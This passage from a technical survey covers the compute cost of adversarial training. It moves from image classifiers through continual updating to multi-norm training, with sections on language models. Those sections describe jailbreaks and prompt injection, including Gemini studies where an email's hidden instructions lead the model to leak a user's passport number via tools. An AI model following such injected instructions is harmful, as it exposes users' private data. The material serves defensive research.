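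Wong and colleagues compared their six minutes with 80 hours for Mądry and colleagues' PGD training and 10 hours for free training. But most of that difference has nothing to do with the attack. They also used a different network, lower-precision arithmetic and a cyclic learning rate, which raises the size of the weight updates and then lowers it again so that training needs far fewer epochs. They then gave all three methods the same advantages and measured the time to reach 45% robust accuracy:

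| Training | Passes per picture per epoch | Time per epoch | Epochs needed | Passes per picture in total | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 7 steps | 8 | 104.9 s | 10 | 80 | 17.5 min |
| Free, $m=8$ | 1 | 13.1 s | 80 | 80 | 17.4 min |
| FGSM, random start | 2 | 25.4 s | 15 | 30 | 6.3 min |

The time per epoch is almost exactly proportional to the number of passes. Free training has the shortest epochs but needs so many of them that it is no faster than PGD. The original PGD code took about 83 hours on the same hardware, so the shared improvements made PGD training about 280 times faster. Cutting the epochs from 205 to 10 gave a factor of about 20, and changes to the network and arithmetic gave a factor of about 14. Replacing PGD with random-start FGSM made training only 2.8 times faster again. A defender with a slow PGD run would therefore do well to improve the training schedule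 before weakening the attack.

The 45% target also favours the fastest method. Wong and colleagues' PGD training reached 50.69% in 69 minutes, while their best single-step run reached 46.06% in 12 minutes. On ImageNet with a limit of 2/255, random-start FGSM took 12 hours and free training took 52 hours. Their robust accuracies were almost identical (43.4% and 43.3%), but free training had higher clean accuracy, at 64.4% against 60.9%.

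### Attacking later, and attacking fewer pictures

A defender can also leave out attacks that contribute little. To identify these, Gupta and colleagues trained a wide CIFAR-10 network with ten-step PGD for 155 epochs, then tested the finished network on adversarial examples made against its weights from earlier epochs. It classified examples from the early epochs about as accurately as unaltered pictures, because later training had removed the weaknesses they exploited. The examples became much more effective around epoch 100, when the training schedule first reduced the learning rate and the weights began to settle.

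Delayed adversarial training starts with ordinary training and adds attacks once the training loss levels off. Gupta and colleagues define this as the loss coming within a set percentage of its average over a set number of previous epochs. Switching later saves more time, but switching after the learning rate has dropped reduces both clean and robust accuracy, because the remaining updates are too small for the network to adapt to the attacks.

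If a fraction $f$ of the epochs are ordinary and the rest use $K$-step PGD, the average number of passes per weight update is

$$f+(1-f)(K+1).$$

With $K=10$ and $f=0.55$, this is 5.5 instead of 11. The measured times agree fairly well. Ordinary training took 2.2 hours, PGD training 14.7 and delayed training 7.8, which implies that about 55% of the epochs were ordinary. (These times also show that pass counts can overstate the slowdown, as ten-step PGD took 6.7 times as long as ordinary training and not 11 times. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) puts the figure at 9. One likely reason is that attack steps can skip the weight gradients.)

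Robust accuracy rose slightly with the delay, from 48.5% to 49.7%. When Gupta and colleagues also stopped training early, training time fell from 10.9 to 4.1 hours and robust accuracy rose from 49.2% to 53.6%. In the same comparison on a smaller network, training time fell from 5.0 to 1.8 hours, but robust accuracy also fell, from 42.3% to 41.6%. The stopping rule used the loss on the test pictures, which may make the early-stopping results look slightly better than they are. All the tests used PGD attacks.

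Delaying adversarial training also saves less time when the schedule is already faster. When Gupta and colleagues roughly halved the number of epochs, the delay saved 28% of the time instead of 47%. A 15-epoch run like Wong and colleagues' leaves even less time to save. On a conventional schedule, delay combines well with other methods. *Reducing Adversarial Training Cost with Gradient Approximation* (2023) confirmed that delayed training kept comparable accuracy on a CIFAR-10 network. Combining the delay with approximate gradients shortened a 563-minute run by about 70%, or 80% with early stopping.

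*Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (2025) applies the same idea to pictures instead of epochs. The defender attacks only the pictures close to the decision boundary, where a small change can flip the answer, or those that matter most to the weight update. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, this gave robustness comparable to full PGD training with as little as a third of the adversarial computation. The whole run speeds up by less, because every picture still needs its training pass. With ten attack steps, cutting the adversarial computation to a third lowers the average from 11 passes per picture to about 4.3, not counting the work of choosing the pictures.

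### Large models and large datasets

All these methods were first tested on fairly small networks. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) made each pass smaller so that they could train networks with up to a billion weights. They used vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and process them together. Halving a picture's width and height leaves a quarter of the patches, and so takes about a quarter of the computation. Their method, AdvXL, trains for a long first stage on 112-pixel pictures with a one-step attack, then for a short second stage on 224-pixel pictures with a three-step attack.

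On ImageNet, the default schedule is 200 epochs followed by 20. If one ordinary epoch on full-sized pictures takes 1 unit of compute, the first stage takes $200\times2\times\tfrac14=100$ units and the second takes $20\times4=80$, for a total of 180. Three-step training on full-sized pictures throughout would take 880 units. Ordinary training on full-sized pictures for 220 epochs would take 220 units, so by this count the two-stage adversarial run needs less compute than ordinary training.

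Wang and colleagues tried several ways of reducing the first stage. The three reduced versions below all use a quarter of the patches:

| Pictures in the first stage | Unaltered | 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Full size | 75.5% | 54.5% |
| Shrunk to 112 pixels | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| One large block kept | 70.6% | 49.3% |
| Random patches kept | 67.3% | 46.5% |

Shrinking the pictures worked best, probably because it keeps the whole scene visible. Using more attack steps in the first stage made almost no difference, as robust accuracy was 52.5%, 52.6% and 52.5% with one, two and three steps. The second stage was essential. Robust accuracy was 39.3% without it, 50.6% when its attack had one step, and 52.5% when it had three, so most of the improvement came from training on full-sized pictures.

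AdvXL used the compute it saved to train on more than a billion pictures from the web, with captions in place of class labels. Its largest model scored 71.0% under AutoAttack on ImageNet with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 4/255, which was 11.4 points above the previous record. The model also beat the best earlier $\ell_\infty$-trained models by about 14 points under $\ell_2$ attacks and 13 points under $\ell_1$ attacks, although it had not trained on either type. But a run can still be very long even when each pass takes little compute. *MIMIR* (2023) points out that AdvXL takes more time than MIMIR does, despite using few epochs, because AdvXL's datasets are so large. *MIMIR* instead begins with pre-training that discards 75% of each picture's patches, and a defender can reuse the pre-trained network for several tasks.

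A defender with a large budget also has to decide how to divide it between model size and dataset size. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* finds that the two should grow at about the same rate if the training data is of high enough quality.

*Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) later applied the staged schedule to CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions. The three stages used 112-, 224- and 336-pixel pictures, with attacks of two, three and four steps. Earlier defenders had only fine-tuned a finished CLIP on ImageNet, because training CLIP already takes a lot of compute and adversarial training often adds 5 to 10 times more. Under attacks with a limit of 4/255, the new model classified 60.0% of ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 42.5% for the best fine-tuned model. The new model was also larger and had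 trained on different data, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the staged adversarial training.

Updating only some of the weights saves memory but doesn't shorten the passes. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) compared this with updating every weight of a vision transformer on CIFAR-10. Peak memory fell from 6.55 to 5.58 GiB, but the estimated time for 40 epochs barely changed, from 4.86 to 4.84 hours, because the method still computes every gradient. LoRA, a popular technique that trains small matrices added to the network, took 7.08 hours.

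### Language models and discrete text

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An attacker can brighten a pixel slightly, but has to replace a token entirely. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{90}$ ways to choose 20 tokens to add to a prompt. The attacker can use gradients to find promising replacements, but gradients describe the effect of very small changes, and replacing a token is a large one. The attacker therefore has to run the model on many candidates, choose the best and repeat. One such attack in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) has 128 rounds, so it needs far more passes than a typical PGD attack on a picture, which has ten steps.

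Adversarial training takes less compute if it reuses attacks from earlier rounds. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), each round adds 200 newly attacked examples to a pool, then trains on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from clean data. This kept compute low enough to adversarially train text classifiers with up to 11.6 billion weights, although the older examples in the pool were made to attack weights that the model no longer has.

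*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* measured how the computation needed for adversarial training grows with model size. It counted all the computation, including the search for attacks, needed to bring attack success down to 10% and keep it there at the next check. On a spam-detection task, all 16 runs, covering eight model sizes, reached that target. The computation grew roughly as model size to the power 0.60, so a model ten times as large needed about four times as much. Each pass through the larger model takes about ten times the computation, so it needed fewer passes. The exponents on two other tasks were 0.35 and 0.40, but the uncertainty is considerable, with an interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the spam task alone. Inserting random tokens is an attack that takes much less computation, but no model trained against it reached the target.

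### Perturbing embeddings and hidden activations

Before a language model processes a token, it converts the token into an embedding, a list of numbers. Embeddings can change by small amounts, so a defender can perturb them with PGD much as if they were pixels. Xhonneux and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, introduced this approach for making language models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers. In outline, the training problem is

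$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S}L_{\text{safe}}\big(\theta,\mathcal E(x)+\delta\big)\Big]+\mathbb{E}\big[L_{\text{useful}}(\theta)\big].$$

Here $\mathcal E(x)$ is the sequence of embeddings for the prompt $x$. The first term trains the model to give a harmless answer even under the worst perturbation that the attack finds. The second term trains it on ordinary requests, because a model could satisfy the first term by refusing everything. With $K$ attack steps, the first term takes about $K+1$ passes, as it would for an image, and the defender no longer has to search through tokens.

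However, a perturbed embedding usually doesn't match any token, so the model trains on inputs that nobody can type. A real jailbreak may also swap in tokens whose embeddings lie far outside the allowed perturbation. Good results against perturbed embeddings therefore don't show that a model resists real jailbreaks, although *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation of why the protection may carry over.

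*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes two later attempts to make training attacks more like real ones while using little compute. MixAT adds some attacks on actual tokens to the embedding attacks and takes roughly as long to run as Xhonneux and colleagues' methods. Other researchers found that training against short adversarial suffixes, strings added to the end of a prompt, can protect against much longer ones, and that the length protected against grows as the square of the length used in training. If this holds widely, defenders can avoid the searches that take the most compute.

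Latent adversarial training perturbs the hidden activations, the numbers that one layer of the model passes to the next. The attack changes these activations directly, so the defender doesn't need to find a prompt that causes the harmful behaviour. Each attack step can also take less compute. If a model has 32 layers and the perturbation comes after the eighth, the first eight layers give the same output at every step, so the defender can compute that output once and then run only the other 24 layers. YOPO also saves compute by skipping layers during the attack, but it runs layers at the start of the network instead of the end. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) tries to reduce the compute for latent training further by learning only small, low-rank changes to the activations.

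Embedding attacks take little computation, but they aren't always worth including. *SecPO* (2026) tested them as a defence against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that the model reads. The baseline trained an eight-billion-weight Llama model to prefer good answers to bad ones, using a fixed set of text attacks. The alternative added ten adjustable embeddings to each example and adjusted them during training to attack the model. Injections succeeded between 2.2% and 7.0% of the time across six configurations, which varied the position of the embeddings and the amount of computation for the attack, compared with 1.8% for the baseline. The extra attack steps therefore didn't improve security in these trials. The baseline's low rate left little room for improvement, and the experiment covers only one model and one training method. Still, it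 suggests that before adopting embedding attacks, a defender should compare them with a fixed set of text attacks, which needs no attack steps during training.

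## Updating a trained model instead of starting again

A defender with a robust model can train it a little further whenever a new attack appears. This takes much less time than training a new model from scratch, but it can undo protection the model already had. Most research on updating is about avoiding that loss.

### Judging a defence by its recovery

The usual definition of robustness describes a game with one round. The defender deploys a model, the attacker attacks it, and the defender loses if the error exceeds a set threshold. In their 2024 position paper, Dai and colleagues object that this definition leaves out what happens next. They expect defenders to lose eventually, because nobody can list all future attacks. On an earlier benchmark with many types of attack, the best defence had a robust accuracy of only 3.3% under the worst attack. They therefore want researchers to judge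 defences by their resilience as well, a security term for the ability to recover from disruption.

Continual adaptive robustness is a version of this goal in which the defender learns how each new attack works, for instance because a research group publishes it. (In the harder version, the defender sees only the altered inputs.) Let $K(t)$ be the set of attacks known at time $t$, and let $\mathcal L(h_t,t)$ be the expected loss of the deployed model $h_t$ when the worst attack in $K(t)$ is used on each input. The defence must satisfy

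$$\mathcal L(h_t,t)\le\begin{cases}\delta_{\text{unknown}}&\text{if an attack appeared less than }\Delta t\text{ ago}\\ \delta_{\text{known}}&\text{otherwise,}\end{cases}\qquad 0<\delta_{\text{known}}<\delta_{\text{unknown}}.$$

The tolerance $\delta_{\text{known}}$ limits the loss in normal times, and $\delta_{\text{unknown}}$ limits it just after a new attack. The grace period $\Delta t$ is the time allowed for recovery. Suppose the loss is the error rate, the tolerances are 50% and 80%, and the grace period is one day. If someone publishes StAdv at noon on Monday, the deployed model must already have a union accuracy of at least 20% against all known attacks, including StAdv. By noon on Tuesday, an updated model must reach at least 50%. The $\ell_2$-trained classifier described earlier would fail the Monday requirement because its accuracy under StAdv is only 2.08%.

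Updating a trained model is a compromise between retraining from scratch and never updating. Retraining from scratch on every known attack each time a new one appears needs a long grace period. Training one model for broad protection and never updating it needs no grace period, but the tolerances have to be loose.

### Sampling attacks by their current error

Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, showed how short an update can be. They started with networks trained against one norm and fine-tuned them, meaning that they continued the training briefly, to resist $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_1$ attacks together. Each batch faces only one type of attack, so an epoch takes about as long as ordinary adversarial training. The probability of choosing attack $p$ is

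$$\Pr(p)=\frac{\text{err}_p}{\text{err}_1+\text{err}_\infty},\qquad p\in\{1,\infty\},$$

where $\text{err}_p$ is the model's average error so far in this epoch on batches attacked with $p$. For example, a network with 92% error under $\ell_1$ and 52% under $\ell_\infty$ would face $\ell_1$ attacks in about 64% of batches. As its $\ell_1$ error falls, the split becomes more even. The defender gets these errors from the training batches and doesn't need to run any extra attacks.

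The formula leaves out $\ell_2$ because a linear classifier that withstands $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ changes also withstands $\ell_2$ changes up to a certain length. Its boundary is flat, so if every allowed $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ change leaves a picture on the correct side, every point between those changes is on the correct side too. With the usual CIFAR-10 limits, the region formed by these changes and the points between them contains all $\ell_2$ changes up to a length of about 0.6, more than the usual limit of 0.5. Without the points in between, it would contain them only up to 0.22. Deep networks aren't linear, so Croce and Hein could only conjecture that the same holds for them. They tested this by varying the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ limits in opposite directions, which kept the predicted $\ell_2$ length the same, and the measured $\ell_2$ robustness barely changed.

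On CIFAR-10, three epochs were enough to change a small $\ell_\infty$-trained network considerably:

| Fine-tuning | Unaltered | $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_2$ | $\ell_1$ | Union | Time per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 48.1% | 59.8% | 7.7% | 7.7% | – |
| One of three norms at random | 83.5% | 43.5% | 68.0% | 47.4% | 41.0% | 161 s |
| Worst of three norms (MAX) | 82.2% | 45.2% | 67.0% | 46.1% | 42.2% | 466 s |
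| $\ell_1$ or $\ell_\infty$, chosen by error | 82.7% | 44.3% | 68.1% | 48.7% | 42.2% | 160 s |

The whole update takes about eight minutes. Fine-tuning almost matched the 42.4% union accuracy that the same method reached when training from scratch. Choosing by error was only slightly better than choosing among three norms at random. On ImageNet, where fine-tuning was limited to one epoch, the advantage for an $\ell_\infty$-trained network was a little larger, at 21.7% against 19.4%.

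This approach is most useful for networks that would take a very long time to retrain. Croce and Hein fine-tuned the most $\ell_\infty$-robust of the large CIFAR-10 networks they tested, which raised its union accuracy from 8.1% to 51.2%, the best result reported at the time. But its $\ell_\infty$ accuracy fell from 65.6% to 54.3%. The method also needs a robust network to start from, as fine-tuning an ordinarily trained one didn't give competitive results.

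Fine-tuning the same large network against $\ell_1$ attacks alone for three epochs raised its $\ell_1$ accuracy to 70.2% but reduced its $\ell_\infty$ accuracy to 33.9%, removing almost half of its original protection.

### Penalising movement in the scores

Researchers who train networks on one task after another call this kind of loss catastrophic forgetting. *Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training* (2025) also reports it in adversarial training, where protection against past attacks gradually weakens as training continues. The standard remedy is replay, which means mixing old attacks into the new training. Dai and colleagues (2025) point out that replay is always possible here because the defender still knows how to generate the old attacks. They extended Croce and Hein's sampling rule to any set of attacks and added a penalty meant to reduce forgetting in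 the first place.

The penalty acts on the logits, the scores that a classifier gives to each class before choosing the highest. Suppose a picture gets 2.0 for cat and 1.0 for dog, and an attack changes these to 1.4 and 1.8. The answer changes from cat to dog, and the scores have moved a distance of $\sqrt{0.6^2+0.8^2}=1$. For a picture $x$, let $s_1(x)$ and $s_2(x)$ be the greatest distances that two attacks can move its scores. If $\mathcal L_1$ and $\mathcal L_2$ are the expected losses under the two attacks, with $\mathcal L_1$ the larger, then with high probability

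$$\mathcal L_1-\mathcal L_2\le\frac{M}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(s_1(x_i)+s_2(x_i)\big)+D.$$

Here $M$ is the most the loss can change when the scores move by one unit. $D$ accounts for the error in estimating the averages from $n$ pictures, and shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$.

The two losses on any picture differ by at most $M$ times the distance between the two attacked lists of scores. That distance is at most the distance from the first attacked list to the clean one plus the distance from the clean one to the second. Averaging over the pictures and adding $D$ proves the bound.

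A defender who knows only the first attack can still reduce the first term, which lowers the limit on the gap whatever the second attack turns out to be. The same reasoning applies during fine-tuning, where a smaller movement under the new attack limits how far the losses under the new and old attacks can differ. Dai and colleagues therefore add this penalty to the adversarial training loss, averaged over the $m$ pictures in a batch:

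$$\frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}s(x_i).$$

Here $s(x_i)$ is the furthest the current training attack can move the scores of picture $x_i$. The weight $\lambda$ was 1 in the initial training and 0.5 in the updates. To save time, they approximated $s(x_i)$ with a single attack step.

The bound gives a reason to use the penalty but doesn't guarantee that it works. The penalty doesn't directly reduce the second term, so its benefit depends on whether making the scores steadier under one attack also makes them steadier under others. The bound also limits only the gap between the losses. A useless model that gives every picture the same scores has no gap, so the defender still needs the ordinary adversarial loss. The theorem also assumes a loss that has a maximum and changes smoothly with the scores. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, has no maximum, and the error rate jumps when the model's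 answer changes.

The experiments support the idea better than the theorem alone. While fine-tuning an $\ell_2$-trained network to resist StAdv, Dai and colleagues tracked how much the scores moved and the gap between union loss and clean loss. The two were clearly correlated, and both stayed lower with the penalty.

### Four attacks in sequence

The main test began with $\ell_2$ attacks on CIFAR-10 and then added StAdv, $\ell_\infty$ and ReColor in turn. The initial training lasted 100 epochs and each update lasted ten. To see how much the network forgot, Dai and colleagues first ran updates that used only the newest attack, with no replay:

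| Latest training attack | $\ell_2$, no penalty | $\ell_2$, penalty | StAdv, no penalty | StAdv, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_2$ | 69.7% | 69.84% | 2.08% | 48.23% |
| StAdv | 45.45% | 62.22% | 54.5% | 61.5% |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 70.53% | 69.15% | 11.17% | 47.33% |
| ReColor | 66.47% | 61.58% | 3.93% | 25.77% |

Fine-tuning on StAdv reduced $\ell_2$ accuracy by about 24 points without the penalty and by less than eight points with it. The $\ell_2$ accuracy recovered when the network trained on $\ell_\infty$, a related attack, but by the end almost all of the StAdv protection was lost. The penalty slowed this decline but did not stop it.

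The first row shows that the penalty also helped before the network had trained on any StAdv examples. Accuracy under StAdv was already 48.23%, which would meet the 20% requirement in the earlier illustration. This benefit seems to depend heavily on the penalty's strength. At half the strength, a network in the twelve-attack test reached only 17.44%.

Replay and the penalty worked best together. After all three updates, union accuracy across the four attacks was 34.92% with both, 29.44% with replay alone and 19.2% with the penalty alone.

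The penalty raises the initial training time from 8.68 to 17.17 hours. The three updates then take 3.47, 2.87 and 3.35 hours, for a total of 26.86 hours. A defender who knows all four attacks from the start has a quicker option, which is to train once from scratch with an attack picked at random for each batch. This takes 13.15 hours and reaches 30.76% union accuracy. A run with the MAX objective, which trains on the worst known attack for each picture, takes 61.09 hours and reaches 37.44%.

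The comparison changes if the attacks arrive one at a time and the defender has to train from scratch after each. The table below adds up the hours that Dai and colleagues report for each run, with union accuracy measured over the attacks known at that point:

| Attacks known | Updating: total hours | Updating: union | Random sampling from scratch: total hours | Random sampling from scratch: union |
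|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_2$ | 17.17 | 69.84% | 8.68 | 69.7% |
| and StAdv | 20.64 | 55.83% | 19.60 | 52.15% |
| and $\ell_\infty$ | 23.51 | 35.68% | 30.52 | 35.46% |
| and ReColor | 26.86 | 34.92% | 43.67 | 30.76% |

From the second new attack onwards, updating takes less time in total than retraining. Retraining with MAX every time would take about 170 hours. Even where the totals are close, updating leaves the model exposed to each new attack for a much shorter time, since an update takes about three hours and retraining with random sampling takes at least 10.9. However, faster updates don't make the tolerances easier to meet. The updated model would pass the 50% requirement after StAdv but fail it after $\ell_\infty$.

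These times are approximate. In another table, Dai and colleagues give 11.15 hours for the same initial run, which would lower the updating total to about 21 hours. They also count every epoch of fine-tuning but count training from scratch only up to its best epoch, which favours training from scratch.

Fine-tuning with MAX is an alternative that needs no penalty. It took 26.75 hours in total, almost exactly the same as replay with the penalty, and reached a slightly higher union accuracy of 36.02%. But each update takes longer as the number of known attacks grows, and the last one took 8.45 hours instead of 3.35.

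### Other datasets and longer sequences

Dai and colleagues repeated the sequence on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and on ImageNette, a ten-class part of ImageNet. They also tried starting with $\ell_\infty$ instead of $\ell_2$. The table shows union accuracy over all four attacks, with replay and the penalty in the updates:

| Dataset | First attack | Updating | Random sampling from scratch | MAX from scratch |
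|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_2$ | 34.92% | 30.76% | 37.44% |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$ | 38.24% | 30.76% | 37.44% |
| ImageNette | $\ell_2$ | 42.62% | 45.71% | 55.31% |
| ImageNette | $\ell_\infty$ | 51.95% | 45.71% | 55.31% |
| CIFAR-100 | $\ell_2$ | 8.11% | 14.57% | 18.74% |
| CIFAR-100 | $\ell_\infty$ | 15.96% | 13.60% | 19.15% |

Training from scratch with MAX does better on both of the other datasets. On ImageNette, updating from $\ell_2$ still saves time, taking about 3.6 hours in total compared with 14.6 for one MAX run. On CIFAR-100, the initial training and three updates took about 31.6 hours, longer than the 22.9 hours of random sampling from scratch, and gave a lower union accuracy. The penalty made the result worse there, as replay alone reached 10.57%. Dai and colleagues think this is because resisting several attacks on CIFAR-100 is already very hard.

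Starting with $\ell_\infty$ gave better results on all three datasets, so the choice of first attack matters a lot. A defender can choose only from the attacks known at the start.

Four attacks is also a short sequence for testing a method meant to keep a model in use for years. *SHIELD* (2025) describes AIR as the first framework for continual adversarial defence, but criticises it for testing only two or three defence tasks. One proposal for handling longer sequences is to let the network grow. *Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing* keeps a shared set of expert modules and, as training goes on, adds routers that control how the network combines them.

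### Adversarial fine-tuning of Gemini

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind adversarially fine-tunes its language model, Gemini, against prompt injections in data that the model retrieves while working for a user. For example, an attacker's email may contain instructions to forward private information, and Gemini may follow them when the user asks for a summary of the latest email.

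They produced the training data in three steps:

1. They created many realistic conversations involving different tools and different kinds of private data.
2. They ran automated attacks to find text that made the model leak the data, then used the successful attacks to generate thousands more.
3. They produced safe responses by adding a warning to the prompt, and kept only those in which the model ignored the attacker and completed the user's request.

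They then fine-tuned the model on these examples and also used reinforcement learning, which rewards good responses. The training included the email tool but not the calendar tool, so the calendar results show whether protection extends to an unfamiliar tool.

To measure the effect, Shi and colleagues ran new attacks against Gemini 2.5, which had this training, and compared the results with those for Gemini 2.0. TAP and Actor Critic generate attacks in ordinary language, while Beam Search looks for effective strings of random tokens. An attack counted as successful if the model called a tool in a way that passed the user's passport number to the attacker:

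| Tool | Attack | Success against Gemini 2.0 | Success against Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email | Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar | Actor Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

The reduction averaged about 47 percentage points but varied widely. Beam Search almost stopped working even on the unfamiliar tool, while TAP remained nearly as effective there as before. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training because the two models also differ in other ways. Shi and colleagues suspect that Gemini 2.5's greater general ability made the reduction smaller for natural-language attacks, since a model that is better at following instructions can also be better at following an attacker's. Both models ran without the public version's extra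 safeguards.

Shi and colleagues also ran an easier test on Gemini 2.5, using 1,799 prompts with attacks developed against Gemini 2.0. The prompts involved five tools that weren't in the fine-tuning data. The attack success rate fell from 92% to 18%. They say they would have wrongly concluded that the model was highly robust if they had tested it only against these older attacks.

The extra training didn't noticeably harm the model's general usefulness. At launch, the Gemini 2.5 Flash preview was level with other leading models on LMArena, a leaderboard based on people's preferences between responses, with a score of 1392. Google DeepMind now runs its attacks continuously against past, current and future versions of Gemini. It doesn't expect training alone to solve the problem, and combines training with defences in the surrounding software and hardware.

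## Training once against many attacks

Even a fast update comes after the attack. Training against many attacks from the start takes one long run, but every copy of the model then already has some resistance when an attack appears. It also avoids a series of updates, during which older protection can fade.

Training a specialist model for each attack and then combining them is a poor substitute for training one model against all of them. Tramèr and Boneh point out that a combination of two classifiers, each robust to one attack, may be robust to neither. Their impossibility proof showed that a single model has limits too, but the conflict between attacks was mild on CIFAR-10.

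### Averaging attacks or choosing the worst

The simplest approach is to train on several attacks that already exist. Let $A_i(x)$ be the picture that attack $i$ produces from $x$. Tramèr and Boneh defined two objectives for $n$ attacks:

$$\text{AVG: }\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}L(\theta,A_i(x),y)\Big]\qquad\text{MAX: }\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{i}L(\theta,A_i(x),y)\Big].$$

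Suppose three attacks on a picture give losses of 0.4, 0.8 and 2.4. AVG trains on all three attacked versions, using their average loss of 1.2. MAX trains only on the third version, with its loss of 2.4. AVG therefore targets the average error across attacks, while MAX targets the error against an attacker who picks the most damaging attack for each picture. Union accuracy measures how well a model holds up against this second kind of attacker.

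MAX and AVG gave similar results. On CIFAR-10 with $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ attacks, union accuracy was 61.1% with MAX and 59.4% with AVG. A network trained on $\ell_\infty$ alone reached 16.4%, and one trained on $\ell_1$ alone reached 53.1%. With $\ell_\infty$ attacks and rotations, AVG came within half a percentage point of MAX. Both differences between MAX and AVG are small for a test on 1,000 pictures.

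Both kinds of network reached 100% accuracy on their training pictures, so they may have memorised the pictures instead of finding features that resist both attacks. Rotating a CIFAR-10 picture leaves black pixels at the edges, so a classifier could get the best possible average accuracy by checking for those pixels and then behaving like the appropriate specialist. The AVG network didn't learn this easy solution.

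AVG and MAX are designed for attackers who use only the attacks on the list, one at a time. Splitting the attack budget between $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ changes helped the attacker little, lowering accuracy only from 61.1% to 58.0%. Against a linear classifier, splitting would not help at all. If a full $\ell_\infty$ attack lowers the correct answer's score by $a$ and a full $\ell_1$ attack lowers it by $b$, using a share $\beta$ of the budget on the first and the rest on the second lowers it by at most $\beta a+(1-\beta)b$, which is never more than the larger of $a$ and $b$. Mixing in rotations lowered accuracy more, and an attack from a family not on the list may lower it further still.

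### Multi steepest descent

MAX runs each attack to the end and then compares the results. Maini, Wong and Kolter, in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, proposed comparing them after every step. In multi steepest descent (MSD), the defender computes one gradient at the current perturbation $\delta^t$ and uses it to take a separate trial step for each norm $p$:

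$$\delta_p^{t+1}=\Pi_p\big(\delta^t+v_p(\delta^t)\big),\qquad \delta^{t+1}=\arg\max_{\delta_p^{t+1}}L(\theta,x+\delta_p^{t+1},y).$$

Here $v_p$ is the step that raises the loss most, according to the gradient, among steps of a fixed size in norm $p$. The projection $\Pi_p$ works as in PGD, with the limit for norm $p$. The defender keeps whichever trial perturbation has the highest loss and starts the next step from there.

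Take a picture with just three values, a current perturbation of $(0, 0, 0.2)$ and a gradient of $(2, -3, 6)$, whose length is 7. The limits and step sizes here are chosen for easy arithmetic:

| Norm | Limit | Step size | After the step | After projection | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ | 0.20 | 0.05 | (0.05, −0.05, 0.25) | (0.05, −0.05, 0.20) | 0.25 |
| $\ell_2$ | 0.30 | 0.07 | (0.02, −0.03, 0.26) | no change | 0.49 |
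| $\ell_1$ | 0.40 | 0.10 | (0, 0, 0.30) | no change | 0.60 |

The last column assumes that the loss is linear over such short distances. In real training, the defender runs each trial picture through the network to get its loss. Here the $\ell_1$ step gives the highest loss, so MSD chooses it. If MSD chooses the $\ell_\infty$ step next time, the projection will cut the third value back to 0.20. Every perturbation used in training therefore satisfies at least one of the three limits, as the threat model requires.

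The $\ell_1$ step changes only the value with the steepest slope, which would make the attack very slow on a real picture. Tramèr and Boneh's $\ell_1$ attack instead changes every value whose slope is above a set percentile, and Maini and colleagues spread each $\ell_1$ step over 5 to 20 values.

They trained the same CIFAR-10 network in each way, with limits of 0.03 for $\ell_\infty$, 0.5 for $\ell_2$ and 12 for $\ell_1$:

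| Training | Unaltered | $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_2$ | $\ell_1$ | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ only | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| MAX | 81.0% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
| AVG | 84.6% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| MSD | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

MSD's union accuracy is one point below its $\ell_\infty$ accuracy, so attacks in the other two norms fool it on only about 1% more of the pictures. On MNIST, MSD again came first with 58.4%, but this time MAX came second with 42.1%, ahead of AVG with 34.9%.

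MAX and MSD both aim to train on the worst perturbation across all the attack types. MAX would do this exactly if each separate attack found its true worst case, so MSD's lead must come from a better search or steadier training. The size of that lead varies. With Tramèr and Boneh's larger network and smaller limits, MSD scored 63.2% against their 61.1% for MAX. Croce and Hein got 42.2% from MAX in a three-epoch update of an $\ell_\infty$-trained network, well above the 34.9% here. The tests weren't identical, but MAX seems to depend heavily on how the defender sets it up.

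### A perceptual distance instead of a norm

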